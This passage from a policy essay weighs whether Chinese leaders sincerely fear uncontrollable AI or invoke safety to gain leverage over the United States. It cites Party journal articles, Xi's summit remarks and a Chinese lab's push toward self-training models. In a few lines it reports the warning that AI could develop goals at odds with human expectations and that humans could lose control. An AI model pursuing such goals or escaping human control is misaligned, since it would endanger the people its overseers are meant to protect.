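That same week, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpreted "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

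A journal for Party members is probably better evidence of what officials believe than a speech to foreigners. Still, the article may express the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

Other Party publications have taken different positions this year. In a May issue of *Qiushi*, Yu (2026), who heads a government research academy, cited Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. The article's title, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, refers to the "competitive landscape". In June, a contributor to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a feature in another Party magazine, Hongqi Wengao, called AI a tool for production with no will of its own. He listed panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic mistakes. An outsider who quoted only one of these articles could make Beijing seem either terrified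 or indifferent.

### Two readings of Beijing

On one reading, China's leaders are sincerely worried. Xi has made the same point about human control at two summits, and people with some standing in the Chinese system have argued for caution. In a February interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained why safety should come first in developing superintelligence (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026). Even Zhong's attack on American policy cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and concludes that the risk is real.

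On the other reading, Beijing talks about safety to slow a stronger rival and obtain its technology. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests in September included looser American chip controls. Zhong ends the commentary by opposing countries that put their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about export controls. Chinese companies also show little sign of holding back. jacquesthibs reports that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the trigger capability that worries people most.

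The second reading fits a lopsided slowdown better than a mutual halt. A halt that bound both sides equally would leave the United States ahead, and McGuire himself notes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that accepted this view would have little use for a verified halt, even if it liked general appeals for human control. If Beijing accepted a verified halt while it was behind, that would be strong evidence that it feared loss of control.

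Both readings may be partly right. Chinese leaders could fear uncontrollable AI, fear American AI more, and see the danger of the first as a useful argument against the second. That would resemble the position of many American officials. Both governments have publicly acknowledged the danger, but neither has announced that it will stop any of its own frontier training because of it. The closest either has come is the incident channel. A government's first report of a failure inside its own borders would be stronger evidence of its fears than another summit speech.
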